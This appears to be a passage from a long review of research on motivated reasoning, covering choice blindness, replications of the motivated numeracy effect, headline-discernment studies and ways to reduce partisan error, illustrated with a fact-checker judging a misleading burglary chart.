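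Party loyalty and reasoning from prior beliefs don't easily explain this, since both should have led people back to their original view, but people argued against it instead. Someone who still holds a planted opinion a week after arguing for it would also pass the test of reflective endorsement.

### Whether arguing made things worse

Among the reversals that people accepted, those who argued moved about 10 points further than those who only acknowledged their answer (the 95 per cent interval is 3 to 16). We can't be sure the arguing caused this difference, because the researchers randomly assigned who would argue but didn't control which reversals people accepted. People who had to argue corrected somewhat more reversals, 53 per cent against 44 in the first experiment and 56 against 46 in the second. This could be chance, but if arguing did help some people notice the reversals, the opinions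 that remained may have been the easiest to move.

Comparing all the reversed answers, whether or not people corrected them, avoids this problem. In that comparison, people who argued moved only about 3 points further than people who acknowledged, and the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment (p = 0.23 and 0.085). On the other hand, Strandberg and colleagues report that people who held their original opinion more strongly did not move less, so weakly held opinions may not have been the easiest to move. The results are consistent with the idea that arguing helps a few more people catch the switch but pushes the others further in the wrong direction. They do not establish that asking for reasons does harm on average.

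In the second experiment, participants' explanations took between 36 and 255 seconds. Among people who accepted a reversal, the length of the explanation made no detectable difference to how far opinions shifted. Among people who eventually corrected one, those who took longer ended up slightly closer to the false answer. The researchers' impression was that these people had often begun to argue for the planted opinion before they realised it wasn't theirs.

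### Who catches the switch

The second experiment also included Frederick's three CRT problems, and people who scored higher on them corrected more of the reversals (p = 0.005). Each additional right answer raised the odds of correcting a reversal by about half. For example, if someone with no right answers had a 40 per cent chance of correcting a reversal, an otherwise similar person with all three right would have about a 70 per cent chance.

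But CRT scores did not detectably affect how far people's opinions moved. High scorers who accepted a reversal seem to have moved about as far as anyone else. Being reflective therefore helped people notice that something was wrong, but there is no sign that it protected those who missed it. If the fact-checker is reflective, she is more likely to look at the chart's axis, but if she doesn't look, her ability to reason may only supply arguments for the wrong verdict.

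It isn't clear why high scorers noticed more. Strandberg and colleagues mention that high scorers may have remembered their earlier answers better, which would have little to do with reflection. The same research group looked for other predictors in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2019), in which 118 people corrected 58 per cent of the reversals. Only the extremity of a person's original answer predicted correction, and not how much the person enjoyed thinking. Enjoying thinking is a different trait from the one the CRT measures, but the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the CRT finding until somebody replicates it.

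### What the switched answers can and cannot show

Strandberg and colleagues do not think their participants were irrational. People often work out what they think by looking at what they have said or done, and a record of your own answer from a few minutes ago is normally good evidence of your opinion. Someone with a vague memory of agreeing and a clear record of disagreeing might sensibly settle in between, which is roughly where the participants ended up a few minutes later. On this interpretation, hearing yourself give reasons for an opinion is further evidence that you hold it.

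In *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues tested whether people have to believe that an altered answer is their own for explaining it to change their later answers. They asked 145 students about their tendency to avoid unpleasant experiences even when these might be useful. Some students then explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered to show less avoidance, and 80 per cent of these students did not notice. Others knowingly explained hypothetical answers altered in the same way. A week later, both groups reported less avoidance on those questions than before, and the researchers found no large difference between the groups.

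These results suggest that explaining an answer can change what people believe even when they know the answer isn't their own. If so, the fact-checker might believe the claim more after her editor asks her to make the best case for it, even just as an exercise. The change did not spread to other questions on the same scale or to related measures such as life satisfaction, so people seem to have revised a few specific answers rather than their whole outlook. Every altered answer also pointed in a direction most people would welcome, which may have made it easier to accept.

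Several features of the Swedish experiments limit how far their results apply. Although there were 372 participants, the evidence for the effect of arguing comes only from the 373 reversals they accepted. Participants were also less confident about those answers than about the ones they corrected (56 against 70 out of 100 in the first experiment, and 58 against 77 in the second). A committed campaigner would probably notice if somebody reversed her opinion on her own cause. But evaluators often have no strong opinion about the item they are judging, so this limit may matter less for them.

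The setting may also have encouraged people to accept the false answers. They saw a record of their own marks on a tablet, and few people expect a survey to show them false answers. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues report that signs of an incompetent experimenter affect the result, so trust in the procedure is probably part of the explanation. Participants who argued also did so aloud to another person, which Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge may have worked as a public commitment. If it did, people might have changed less had they reasoned in private.

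Later work has extended some of these findings beyond Swedish students. Strandberg describes two experiments during the 2016 American election in which false feedback led both Democrats and Republicans to express less polarised views of Clinton and Trump. There is less evidence that such changes last. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, switching people's choices between faces altered their preferences at first, but not a week later. The students who explained altered answers about avoidance had changed after a week, but that experiment had no group who merely acknowledged the altered answers, so it is unclear how much of the change came from explaining them.

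## Whether reasoning skill widens the partisan gap: replications and pooled data

The accounts differ most on whether the partisan gap is wider among people who reason well. The motivated-reasoning account predicts that it is, and the lazy-thinking account predicts that it is not. On the prior-belief account, reasoning skill may make people rely more on their prior beliefs but not more on their party. The view that reasoning is mostly justification makes no clear prediction, because people of any ability can find a reason for a judgment they have already made.

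The best-known evidence that reasoning skill widens the partisan gap is the handgun experiment, in which Kahan and colleagues estimated that the gap was about 20 percentage points wider among highly numerate people. Researchers call this motivated numeracy, meaning that skill with numbers helps people read data correctly only when the answer suits their side.

### A dispute about sample size

Ballarini and Sloman were among the first to try to replicate Kahan's result. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), they found that people tended to read political data in a way that suited their side, but that the most numerate people were not the most biased. They described this as a failure to replicate.

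Kahan objected, and a post on a statistics blog, *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), reproduces the emails that followed. He complained that the new study had too few participants, and that they varied too little in numeracy and politics to test his finding. Sloman agreed that he could have had more people and more conservatives, but he stood by the result. He said that each participant had solved more problems than in the original experiment, and that the effects he and Ballarini found were "not just random noise".

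In a guest post on Kahan's blog, the psychologist Mark Brandt explains why the extra problems do not help much. Asking the same people more questions gives a better estimate of how they respond to different problems. But motivated numeracy concerns differences between people, and the study had only 66 students, of whom 1 per cent, presumably one student, were conservative.

Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of participants. Kahan's estimate that the gap widens by 20 points had a margin of 16 points with 1,111 people. With 66 people, the margin would have been about four times as wide, or roughly 66 points. Even if the repeated problems narrowed it somewhat, a study that imprecise could not distinguish a 20-point widening from no change.

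A reader's comment on the blog post gives a classroom example of the same mistake. One researcher tests 60 people and finds a statistically significant effect. Another tests 20, finds no significant effect, and concludes that the first result did not replicate, although the two estimates are almost the same size.

Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters then generalised the complaint in a working paper. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, summarise the pair as arguing that researchers need a large sample that resembles the American public, and that failures to find the effect might be due to small convenience samples, made up of whoever is easiest to recruit. This is a fair criticism of a study of 66 students, and it implies that the effect should reappear in larger, more varied samples.

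### Larger samples and other topics

Stagnaro and colleagues cite ten earlier attempts by other teams, and count one that found the effect, six that did not and three with mixed results. This tally is only a rough guide. The six failures include Ballarini and Sloman's study of students and *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, although Connor, Sullivan and colleagues report in that paper's abstract that they reproduced the effect. Asking what each experiment could have detected is more useful.

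Of ten replication attempts, the one clear success was an Australian experiment by Nurse and Grant on the risks of climate change. Replication by an independent team in another country is good evidence that the original result was not limited to American arguments about guns, though one success in ten could also be luck.

A Swedish experiment by Lind and colleagues is harder for Kahan to dismiss, because it had 1,015 participants, nearly as many as his, and showed a clear gap. Participants interpreted a table about immigration and crime. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, report that 69.3 per cent got the answer right when it suited their outlook and 50.5 per cent when it did not, a gap of 19 points. Lind and colleagues did not find that the gap was wider among numerate people.

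Gustafsson and colleagues also describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who varied how difficult the tables were. People did better on the easy tables but were almost as partisan about them, and numeracy again made no difference to the gap. This may not be a fair test of Kahan's explanation, which works only if the table tempts people into a wrong answer. In one of the difficult tables, the first row had 25 cases against 7 and the second had 32 against 18. The shares are 78 and 64 per cent, so anyone who noticed only that 25 is more than 7 would have got the right answer.

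Persson and colleagues published their plan for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) before they collected the data, so they could not try several analyses and report only the one that worked. Stagnaro and colleagues count the results as mixed. But in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues say the replication found no evidence that skill increases the bias.

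In that later paper, Maguire and colleagues reported testing 1,500 Americans just before the 2020 presidential election. They put Kahan's numbers into tables about face masks, lockdowns, vaccines and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. Republicans and Democrats did equally well whether or not the answer suited their party, so there was no partisan gap for numeracy to widen.

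Numeracy did not predict accuracy either, which is strange for an arithmetic problem and suggests that many people skipped the arithmetic and answered from what they already believed. Another table, which the researchers meant to be non-political, compared COVID-19 patients with flu patients. Regardless of what the table showed, 86 per cent of people said that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19. When the table showed that it was more common with flu, 91 per cent got it wrong. Both parties shared these beliefs, so the experiment is good evidence that prior beliefs can override the data on the page, but it provides little evidence about party loyalty.

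Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, changed the design to measure each person's bias. They showed British participants two tables about rules to cut carbon emissions, one showing that the rules worked and the other showing equally strongly that they backfired. Participants rated each table from 1 (the rules increase emissions) to 6 (they reduce them). Someone who gives the first table a 5 should give its mirror image a 2. If she gives it a 4, she is leaning two points towards the rules.

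People leaned slightly towards the conclusion they favored. The correlation between attitude and lean was 0.09 in the first study, with 556 people, and 0.11 in the second, with 1,198. In the first study, the lean was somewhat stronger among numerate people, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.073). In the second, which was preregistered, there was no sign of this difference (p = 0.907). Numerate people in both studies were better at seeing that the two tables supported opposite conclusions.

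Kahan could reply that British people do not treat rules on emissions as a sign of group loyalty, and Hutmacher and colleagues found that left-right outlook was unrelated to the bias. Showing people both tables may also have made them more cautious. These studies count against the idea that numerate people generally argue harder for what they want to believe, but they are weaker evidence against Kahan's narrower claim about beliefs that signal group loyalty.

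The most recent of these experiments again reproduced part of his result. Gustafsson and colleagues gave 974 people in Britain either the skin-cream problem or one about whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for Islamic extremism. They measured skill with three numeracy problems and three CRT problems. High scorers were right 88.5 per cent of the time about skin cream but only 68.3 per cent of the time about prayer rooms. Low scorers did badly on both (40.8 and 47.0 per cent).

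Skilled people therefore did about 20 points worse on political problems, much as they had in Kahan's experiment. If motivated numeracy were right, the drop would depend on whether the answer suited the person's ideology, but Gustafsson and colleagues detected no such difference. Skilled people may have put less effort into any problem on which they already had an opinion. However, the analysis was unplanned, and with only the 323 people who scored highest or lowest on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, it could have missed a moderate effect.

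### A test on a representative American sample

To answer the objection about samples, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people, twice as many as in the original experiment, from AmeriSpeak, a panel built by random sampling to represent the American population. They consulted one of the original authors beforehand, who agreed that the panel was representative enough. Two of the team, Tappin and Rand, had argued against Kahan's theory in earlier work, so it helps that they preregistered the study.

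Each participant got one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. Pretesting had indicated that all five strongly divided Democrats and Republicans. Participants stated their position, took a nine-question numeracy test and then read a table that used Kahan's numbers to compare cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not. The researchers randomly chose whether the table showed that the policy had increased or decreased the outcome, such as gun deaths.

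People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics (95 per cent interval 5.2 to 13.5). More numerate people were also more accurate, and this time numeracy helped about equally whether the answer suited their politics (coefficient 0.111) or not (0.110). The interaction, which measures how much the partisan gap changes as numeracy rises, was 0.002, so the gap was about the same at every level of numeracy. This was true of both liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans.

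On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the result tended in the opposite direction. The gap was 19 points among people with below-median numeracy and 2 points among those above the median. Only taxation somewhat resembled the original experiment. Neither of these interactions was statistically significant (p = 0.089 and 0.069), and each topic had only about 470 participants, so the results don't establish that numeracy reduces bias about guns or increases it about taxes.

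The partisan gap remained, but it was much smaller than the gaps Kahan and colleagues had estimated, which were 25 percentage points for less numerate partisans and 45 for more numerate ones. Those estimates came from a model of people with clear party loyalties, so the comparison is not exact. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for what people already believed about the policy, people were still 8.1 points more likely to be right when the correct answer was politically welcome. They were a further 6 points more likely to be right when it matched their prior belief.

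These results don't fully fit any of the accounts that make a prediction. People favored their own side, as Kahan says, but more skilled people did not do so more. If the gap came only from a failure to think, it should have been smaller among people who were good at the arithmetic, but it was not. Prior beliefs mattered, but so did politics. The influence of prior beliefs did not increase with numeracy (p = 0.80), although Tappin and his colleagues had earlier found that it increased with cognitive sophistication. Stagnaro and colleagues conclude that some form of motivated thinking exists, but that skilled reasoning does not drive it.

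### Reflection and side in 31 headline experiments

Studies of news headlines have found a different result. Sultan and colleagues fitted one signal detection model to the pooled original data from 31 American experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments about whether headlines were true.

People who scored higher on the CRT had much better discernment. The difference between someone one standard deviation above the average CRT score and someone one standard deviation below it was 0.66 (interval 0.52 to 0.81), larger than the effects of age, party or education. Average discernment was 1.19, so the model's estimates for these two people are about 1.52 and 0.86. High scorers were also somewhat stricter about headlines in general.

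Higher CRT scores went with better discernment, but education had no clear effect on it (0.07, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.13). More educated people were slightly more likely to call headlines true, whether or not they were.

In the same model, people were also readier to accept headlines that suited their politics, with an effect of 0.29 on the threshold. There was some motivated reflection too, since this partisan gap was larger among people with high CRT scores, with an interaction of 0.16 (interval 0.09 to 0.24). On that estimate, the gap between thresholds for friendly and unfriendly headlines is about 0.21 for someone one standard deviation below average on the CRT and 0.37, or about three-quarters wider, for someone one standard deviation above.

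Sultan and colleagues advise caution about this result because the effect is small. There are other reasons for caution in their data. Eight of the 31 experiments had not measured analytic thinking, so the researchers gave everyone in them an average score. Those people increase the number of participants but cannot help show whether reflective people are more partisan. The researchers also relied on GPT-4, an AI model, to rate which party each headline favored, though its ratings agreed with human ones 88 per cent of the time.

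A more basic problem is that headlines favouring a reader's own side may also be more familiar to that reader. In the six experiments that measured familiarity, people were far more likely to believe headlines they recognised, whether true or false. If reflective people follow their own side's news more closely, familiarity could explain some of their apparent partisanship. Sultan and colleagues raise this possibility for the partisan gap in general, but they could not include familiarity in their main model because too few experiments had measured it.

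Sultan and colleagues cite one earlier signal detection study that found motivated reflection and one, by Batailler and colleagues, that did not. Hubeny and colleagues have since tested for it in two preregistered studies. In the first, 274 Americans judged 80 political headlines. In the second, 222 people, most of them British, judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines. The researchers sorted these statements by whether they fit each person's attitude to the vaccines. Participants also took a seven-question CRT that included four questions without numbers, so that scores would depend less on arithmetic.

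People with higher CRT scores had better discernment in both studies (correlations of 0.30 and 0.32). Their partisan gap was slightly wider in the first study (0.11) and slightly narrower in the second (−0.12), but neither correlation was statistically significant. Hubeny and colleagues also measured actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, which some psychologists define as a set of habits for avoiding bias toward those views. It was no more reliably related to the gap than CRT scores were.

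The partisan gap was large, averaging 0.66 in the first study and 0.90 in the second, and it predicted which falsehoods people believed. Thoughtful people showed it too. But two studies of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the pooled data, which is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.1 in the first study. The correlation in that study was 0.11, while the second study's result tended in the opposite direction. Together they don't support motivated reflection, but they don't rule out a weak version of it, at least for political news.

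### How errors can fall while the gap grows

The same people can be both better judges and more partisan, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people who reflect little have a discernment of 0.8. Their threshold is −0.1 for friendly headlines and +0.1 for unfriendly ones, so they are slightly more lenient towards their own side. People who reflect a lot have twice the discernment, 1.6, but their thresholds are further apart, at −0.25 and +0.25.

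Rearranging the formulas for discernment and threshold gives the share of false headlines that each group accepts:

*z*(*FA*) = −*d′*/2 − *c*

For unreflective people judging friendly headlines, this is −0.4 + 0.1, or −0.3. On a standard bell curve, 38 per cent of the area lies to the left of −0.3, so they accept 38 per cent of false friendly headlines. The formula for true headlines is the same, except that *d′*/2 is positive. The table gives all the results.

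| | Unreflective people | Reflective people |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Threshold for friendly headlines | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Threshold for unfriendly headlines | +0.1 | +0.25 |
| Friendly falsehoods accepted | 38% | 29% |
| Unfriendly falsehoods accepted | 31% | 15% |
| Friendly true headlines accepted | 69% | 85% |
| Unfriendly true headlines accepted | 62% | 71% |

Reflective people do better in every row that concerns accuracy. They believe fewer false stories and more true ones from both sides. With equal numbers of each kind of headline, they make mistakes about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for unreflective people.

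People accept more falsehoods that favor their own party than falsehoods that favor the other, and the gap is 7 points among unreflective people and 14 among reflective people. Reflective people accept the friendly falsehoods about twice as often as the unfriendly ones, whereas unreflective people accept the two kinds at fairly similar rates. Reflection therefore helps when measured by the number of errors, but makes people more partisan when measured by the gap.

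The pooled headline data suggest a milder version of this. If we take the estimates from Sultan and colleagues and leave out the effects they could not distinguish from zero, a person one standard deviation below average on the CRT would accept about 40 per cent of false headlines that suit their politics and 32 per cent of those that don't. A person one standard deviation above average would accept about 24 and 14 per cent. Because high scorers reject most false headlines of both kinds, the gap grows only from 8 to 10 percentage points, even though their thresholds for the two kinds are three-quarters further apart.

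The more reflective person's remaining errors are more one-sided, however. About 63 of every 100 falsehoods she believes favor her side, compared with about 55 for the less reflective person. This matters when other people rely on an evaluator's verdicts. A newspaper with reflective fact-checkers would print fewer corrections, but a larger share of them might concern claims the fact-checkers had wanted to be true. Readers on the other side could reasonably complain about that pattern even as the paper became more accurate.

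### Why tables and headlines may give different answers

The two kinds of study may not disagree. Stagnaro and colleagues had only one answer from each person, and their margin of error for the partisan gap was about 4 points. The margin for the difference in that gap between the more numerate and less numerate halves of the sample would be about 8 points. If motivated reflection worked on tables as it seems to on headlines, it would widen the gap by about 5 or 6 points. The Stagnaro study is therefore strong evidence against the 20-point effect Kahan reported, but it could have missed one as small as Sultan and colleagues found.

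Sultan and colleagues suspect that some of the confusion arises because researchers use similar names for different measures. The table experiments mostly measured numeracy, and the headline experiments measured cognitive reflection. Being good with percentages helps directly with a table of numbers but not with a headline about a politician's private life. The cognitive reflection test (CRT) may also measure a habit of doubting first impressions, which could make people doubt unwelcome headlines in particular. But the measures overlap. Gustafsson and colleagues, for example, included CRT problems in their score and still found no sign that skilled people favored their side more.

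The tasks also differ in how much they leave to a person's judgment. A table contains everything needed to work out the answer. Once a numerate partisan has compared 74.8 per cent with 83.6 per cent, she would have to ignore her own calculation to give the answer she prefers. A headline usually gives a careful reader nothing to calculate, so she has to ask whether the story is plausible, and her answer depends on what she already believes about the people in it. If reflective people check stories against their beliefs more thoroughly, their thresholds will move further apart even if they have no wish to help their party.

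This explanation fits the experiments on climate arguments, where extra time increased the influence of people's prior beliefs but did not detectably increase the influence of their party. It also fits Stagnaro and colleagues' finding that numerate people did not rely more on their prior beliefs: if the explanation is right, those who did the sum had no need to. However, nobody seems to have tested it directly by giving the same people both tasks and measuring their prior beliefs, numeracy and CRT scores.

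All of these data compare people who differ in reasoning skill. When Bago and colleagues instead varied how long people had to think, the partisan gap stayed about the same. Reflective people might have a wider gap because they have spent years collecting political knowledge, in which case ten more minutes of thinking would not produce the same gap in other people.

The fact-checker's chart is more like a table than a headline because she can check the claim against the numbers on its axis. If she reads those numbers, the results from the representative sample suggest that her reasoning skill will help her about as much as it would with a chart she disliked. If she instead spends the time asking whether fewer police would lead to more burglaries, she is judging the chart the way people judge headlines. Her skill may then make her a better judge of most claims but leave her more lenient towards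 this one.

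## Which ways of making people think more correct their errors

An editor can't make a fact-checker a more reflective person in ten minutes, but he can give her more time, pay her for correct verdicts, suggest a way of checking, or tell her that she will have to explain her decision. Comparing people with high and low CRT scores is a poor way to find out which of these would help, because high scorers may be more accurate for reasons other than thinking more.

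The usual interpretation of the test is that nearly everyone thinks of the tempting answer first and that high scorers then correct it. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) questioned this in *The smart intuitor*. They gave people reasoning problems in the two-response design and found that more able people usually gave the right answer in their hurried first response, and less often started with a wrong answer and corrected it later. Perhaps they had solved so many similar problems that the right answer came to mind without effort.

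Something similar may happen with news. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 Americans to judge 32 headlines, half of them true. Some participants had six seconds per headline and the others had no limit. Everyone also took a version of the CRT with little arithmetic in it. One question asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second. (The tempting answer is first, but the right answer is second.)

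High scorers were better at telling true headlines from false ones, and the six-second limit did not clearly change their advantage. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the limit could have cut that advantage by more than half. Still, high scorers also did better on the hurried answers in the two-response experiment, so low scorers won't necessarily catch up by thinking longer.

Critics also say the CRT mostly measures arithmetic. In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, scores on four CRT questions had a correlation of 0.52 with how well students read political data, compared with 0.17 for five ordinary numeracy questions. That suggests the CRT measures more than arithmetic, although three of the ordinary questions were so easy that they could hardly separate good students from weak ones.

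### A few more seconds

People made about one extra mistake in 32 headlines when they had a six-second limit. They judged 69.6 per cent correctly with the limit and 72.7 per cent without it. In the two-response experiment, extra time had only reduced belief in false headlines, but here it also increased belief in true ones. For headlines that people had not seen before, the model's estimates imply that people without the limit accepted about 63 per cent of the true ones and 13 per cent of the false ones, while people with the limit accepted about 60 and 18 per cent.

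People set a lower threshold for accepting headlines that suited their politics, and this partisan gap was the same in both groups, regardless of time. The margin of error rules out a change in the gap of more than about two-fifths in either direction.

One result hints that reflective people may use their time to favor their side. Without a time limit, the partisan gap was wider among high CRT scorers (0.11, interval 0.01 to 0.22), and with the limit this pattern was no longer clear. But the groups with and without the limit did not differ reliably, so we can't conclude that time caused the pattern.

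Swedish researchers asked 1,211 adults to work out from tables of invented data whether taking in refugees had raised crime and whether gender quotas had harmed companies. Some had 45 seconds per table, and the others had no time limit. Those with the time limit made more mistakes. People whose outlook conflicted with the right answer did worse, by 14 percentage points on refugees and 13 on quotas. The time limit had no detectable effect on either gap.

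All these experiments compare a little thought with slightly more. People typically took 32 seconds to answer a Swedish table under the time limit and 56 seconds without it. In a pilot of the headline study, half the judgments took less than 6.9 seconds even when nobody was hurrying. It is therefore uncertain what ten minutes of thought would do. The gains might continue, or people might run out of things to check and start collecting arguments. In the climate change experiments, where people read arguments instead of headlines, extra time made them rely more on what they already believed.

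### Paying for right answers

If people make mistakes because they don't care enough to check, or because they would rather support their side, paying them to be accurate should help. Rathje and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, offered Americans small payments for judging political headlines correctly. In four experiments with 3,364 people, payment improved accuracy and narrowed the partisan gap by about 30 per cent, mainly by making people more willing to believe true stories that favored the other party. When people were paid to identify stories their political allies would like, accuracy fell.

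Paying participants reduced the gap, which giving them extra seconds had not done. But the payment may not have changed their minds. Some people call an unwelcome story false in a survey because they enjoy supporting their party, even though they privately suspect it is true. Paying them would lead them to admit what they already thought. That would be useful to a pollster, but the fact-checker sincerely believes the burglary claim, so a bonus won't help her unless it makes her look at the chart again.

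Paying people for accuracy also didn't remove the gap. In the time-pressure experiment, everybody earned five pence for each correct judgment and still favored their own side. That study had no unpaid group, so it can't show how much payment narrowed the gap.

Paying for right answers is also difficult in practice because somebody must know them, and an editor who did would not need a fact-checker. He could have a few of the fact-checker's verdicts checked thoroughly each month and base her pay on the results. She would then have a reason to be careful with all of them, though she might not know how.

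### Being fair and considering the opposite

The simplest instruction is to be fair. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston tested it with the materials from the death-penalty experiment. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite result.

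Students who tried to be unbiased still preferred the study that agreed with them and still reported moving further towards their own side, much as students given no instruction did. Those who considered the opposite did neither. This is probably because biased people usually think they are already being fair, so an instruction to be fair gives them nothing new to do. When asked about the opposite result, they have to make a specific comparison, which may not favour their side.

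For example, the fact-checker could ask herself whether she would have accepted the chart if the second bar had been half as tall as the first. Because she opposed the police budget cut, she would probably have suspected a trick and read the axis. She can ask this without pretending to have no opinion. She may still reasonably think that burglaries are more likely to rise than fall when there are fewer police, but the axis starts at 380 whether or not she is right.

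The 1984 experiment is small and old, and its student participants reported their own changes of mind. It improves on the original death-penalty experiment because the researchers compared groups that read the same evidence with different instructions.

Ballarini and Sloman later tried something similar with tables and charts. Before answering, some students had to choose the interpretation that best explained the data. For a table about handguns, the options were the two tempting shortcuts and the correct comparison of proportions. The other students answered without seeing these interpretations. The table below shows how often students were right overall, and how much more often they were right when the correct answer suited their politics.

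| | Right answers, no interpretations | Right answers, with interpretations | Partisan gap, no interpretations | Partisan gap, with interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More numerate students | 43% | 68% | 25 points | 3 points |
| Less numerate students | 28% | 13% | 26 points | 11 points |

The gap narrowed in both groups, but only the more numerate students became more accurate. They evidently recognised the right method when they saw it, even if they had not used it unprompted. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people judge arguments better than they produce them.

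The less numerate students did worse after weighing the interpretations. The shortcuts may have sounded convincing, and choosing one may have committed them to the wrong answer. These students got almost everything wrong, so their gap could not be very wide. An editor who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that the exercise had improved their judgment.

These figures are rough because the main analysis included only 55 students. Some of the more numerate students may also have guessed the study's purpose. About a third of those who saw the interpretations said they had suspicions about the study, and one thought it was probably about how beliefs affect the reading of data. But students who guessed the purpose still had to work out which answer was right. The bigger problem is that the researchers gave the students the correct method along with the wrong ones. People who have to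 think of the alternatives themselves may never come up with the correct method.

### Ten minutes of research

Connor and colleagues gave 746 people, most of them British, the same ten minutes as the fact-checker to research either immigration policy or how well medical treatments work. Half used a website that linked articles to their rebuttals, and half searched the internet freely. They then interpreted one of Kahan's tables, about either skin cream or a policy meant to reduce radicalisation among immigrants.

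Only 43 per cent got the right answer, and the kind of research they had done made no detectable difference. People still did better when the table suited their politics. The experiment had no group that did no research, so nobody can tell whether the ten minutes helped. The best available comparison is Kahan's American experiment, where 41 per cent were right, which gives little reason to think they did. The rebuttal website also failed for some participants, and the team could afford fewer than half of the 1,600 people it had planned to recruit.

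It isn't surprising that general research did so little, since reading about whether medicine works does not teach anyone to compare 223 out of 298 with 107 out of 128. Connor and colleagues contrast their task with an experiment by Scherer and others on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In that experiment, more numerate people made the mistake less often when they had to give reasons for both the right and the wrong answer. Giving those reasons, unlike doing general research, required thinking about the question itself.

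The fact-checker could easily spend ten minutes learning about policing and crime without correcting her mistake about the chart.

### Changing the display instead of the person

Some errors disappear when the right comparison is easy to make. Besides testing motivated numeracy, Yu and Opfer tried a different way of showing Kahan's figures. They drew the two groups of cities as horizontal lines of equal length, coloring the share of cities where crime fell green and the share where it rose red. Readers can see which group has the larger green share without dividing.

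Of their 1,000 participants, 56 per cent were right when they first saw the lines and 43 per cent when they first saw the table. The lines helped about equally with handguns and skin cream, although the researchers had expected them to help more with handguns by reducing political bias. The researchers also found no sign that the lines changed how numeracy and politics combined to affect answers. Like extra time with headlines, the lines made people more accurate without making them less partisan.

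Afterwards, everyone saw the same data again in the other format. People who had started with the lines were right about the table 50 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent among those who started with the table. Yu and Opfer suggest that they had learned something about reading tables from the lines. But the right answer was the same both times, so they may have repeated their first answer. People who had started with the table did slightly worse on the lines than those who saw the lines first (52 against 56 per cent). That could be chance, or they too may have repeated their first answer.

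A redrawn chart would help the fact-checker even more. If the vertical axis started at zero, the bars for 400 and 420 burglaries would be almost the same height, and she would see that burglaries had not doubled. But the person who wants to mislead her draws the chart. A newspaper could have its staff redraw every chart from the underlying numbers before anyone judges the claim. That would protect her even when she was tired or wanted to believe the claim.

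### Having to answer to somebody

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that you will have to justify your judgment to someone. The evidence on whether it makes people more careful is mixed. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, list studies in which accountable people made better-calibrated probability estimates and paid more attention to evidence against their hypotheses. In other studies they list, accountability made people more defensive or led them to be distracted by uninformative details.

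In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and concluded that people think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability nearly always affects decisions, but that only some carefully designed kinds make people more self-critical.

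A sensible person who knows what her audience thinks can prepare by agreeing with it. If she doesn't know, she has to expect objections from any direction, and the best preparation is to look for them herself. But once she has taken a position, admitting an objection may make her look foolish or weak, so she prepares by thinking of replies.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested all three predictions with 325 people. The topics were the death penalty, affirmative action, a freeze on nuclear weapons and tuition fees at the University of California. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend their views to another participant in a recorded conversation, and the researchers told some of them that this person was liberal or conservative. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts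 on each issue before stating their position, and half did so afterwards.

Two raters scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric would get a 1. Someone who felt that terrible crimes deserve it but worried about executing an innocent person would get a 3, and someone who worked out when each concern should outweigh the other would get a 5. The table shows the average scores.

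| Whom they expected to answer to | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face someone whose politics they did not know made people's thinking more complex if they had not yet taken a position, and simpler if they had. People who knew the other person's politics shifted their own views towards that person's. On a scale from 1 (conservative) to 7 (liberal), those who expected a liberal averaged 5.49, those who expected a conservative 4.37, and those who expected nobody 4.80. Their views shifted only if they had written down their thoughts first, so thinking seems to have helped them move towards the other person's view.

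The top row also applies to the fact-checker. Tetlock and colleagues predicted that taking a position would simplify people's thinking even in private, but it did not. If she reconsiders the burglary claim on her own, without having to justify her first verdict to anyone, this experiment gives no reason to expect her to become defensive. She is more likely to become defensive when her editor asks her to explain that verdict.

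However, more complex thinking is not necessarily more accurate. There is no agreed right answer on the death penalty, so the experiment could not show whether anyone's judgment improved. When a question does have a right answer, extra considerations may even get in the way. The burglary claim depends on one number on an axis, and a balanced account of the causes of crime would score well for complexity without mentioning that number. More encouragingly, accountable people in some of Tetlock's earlier experiments relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident.

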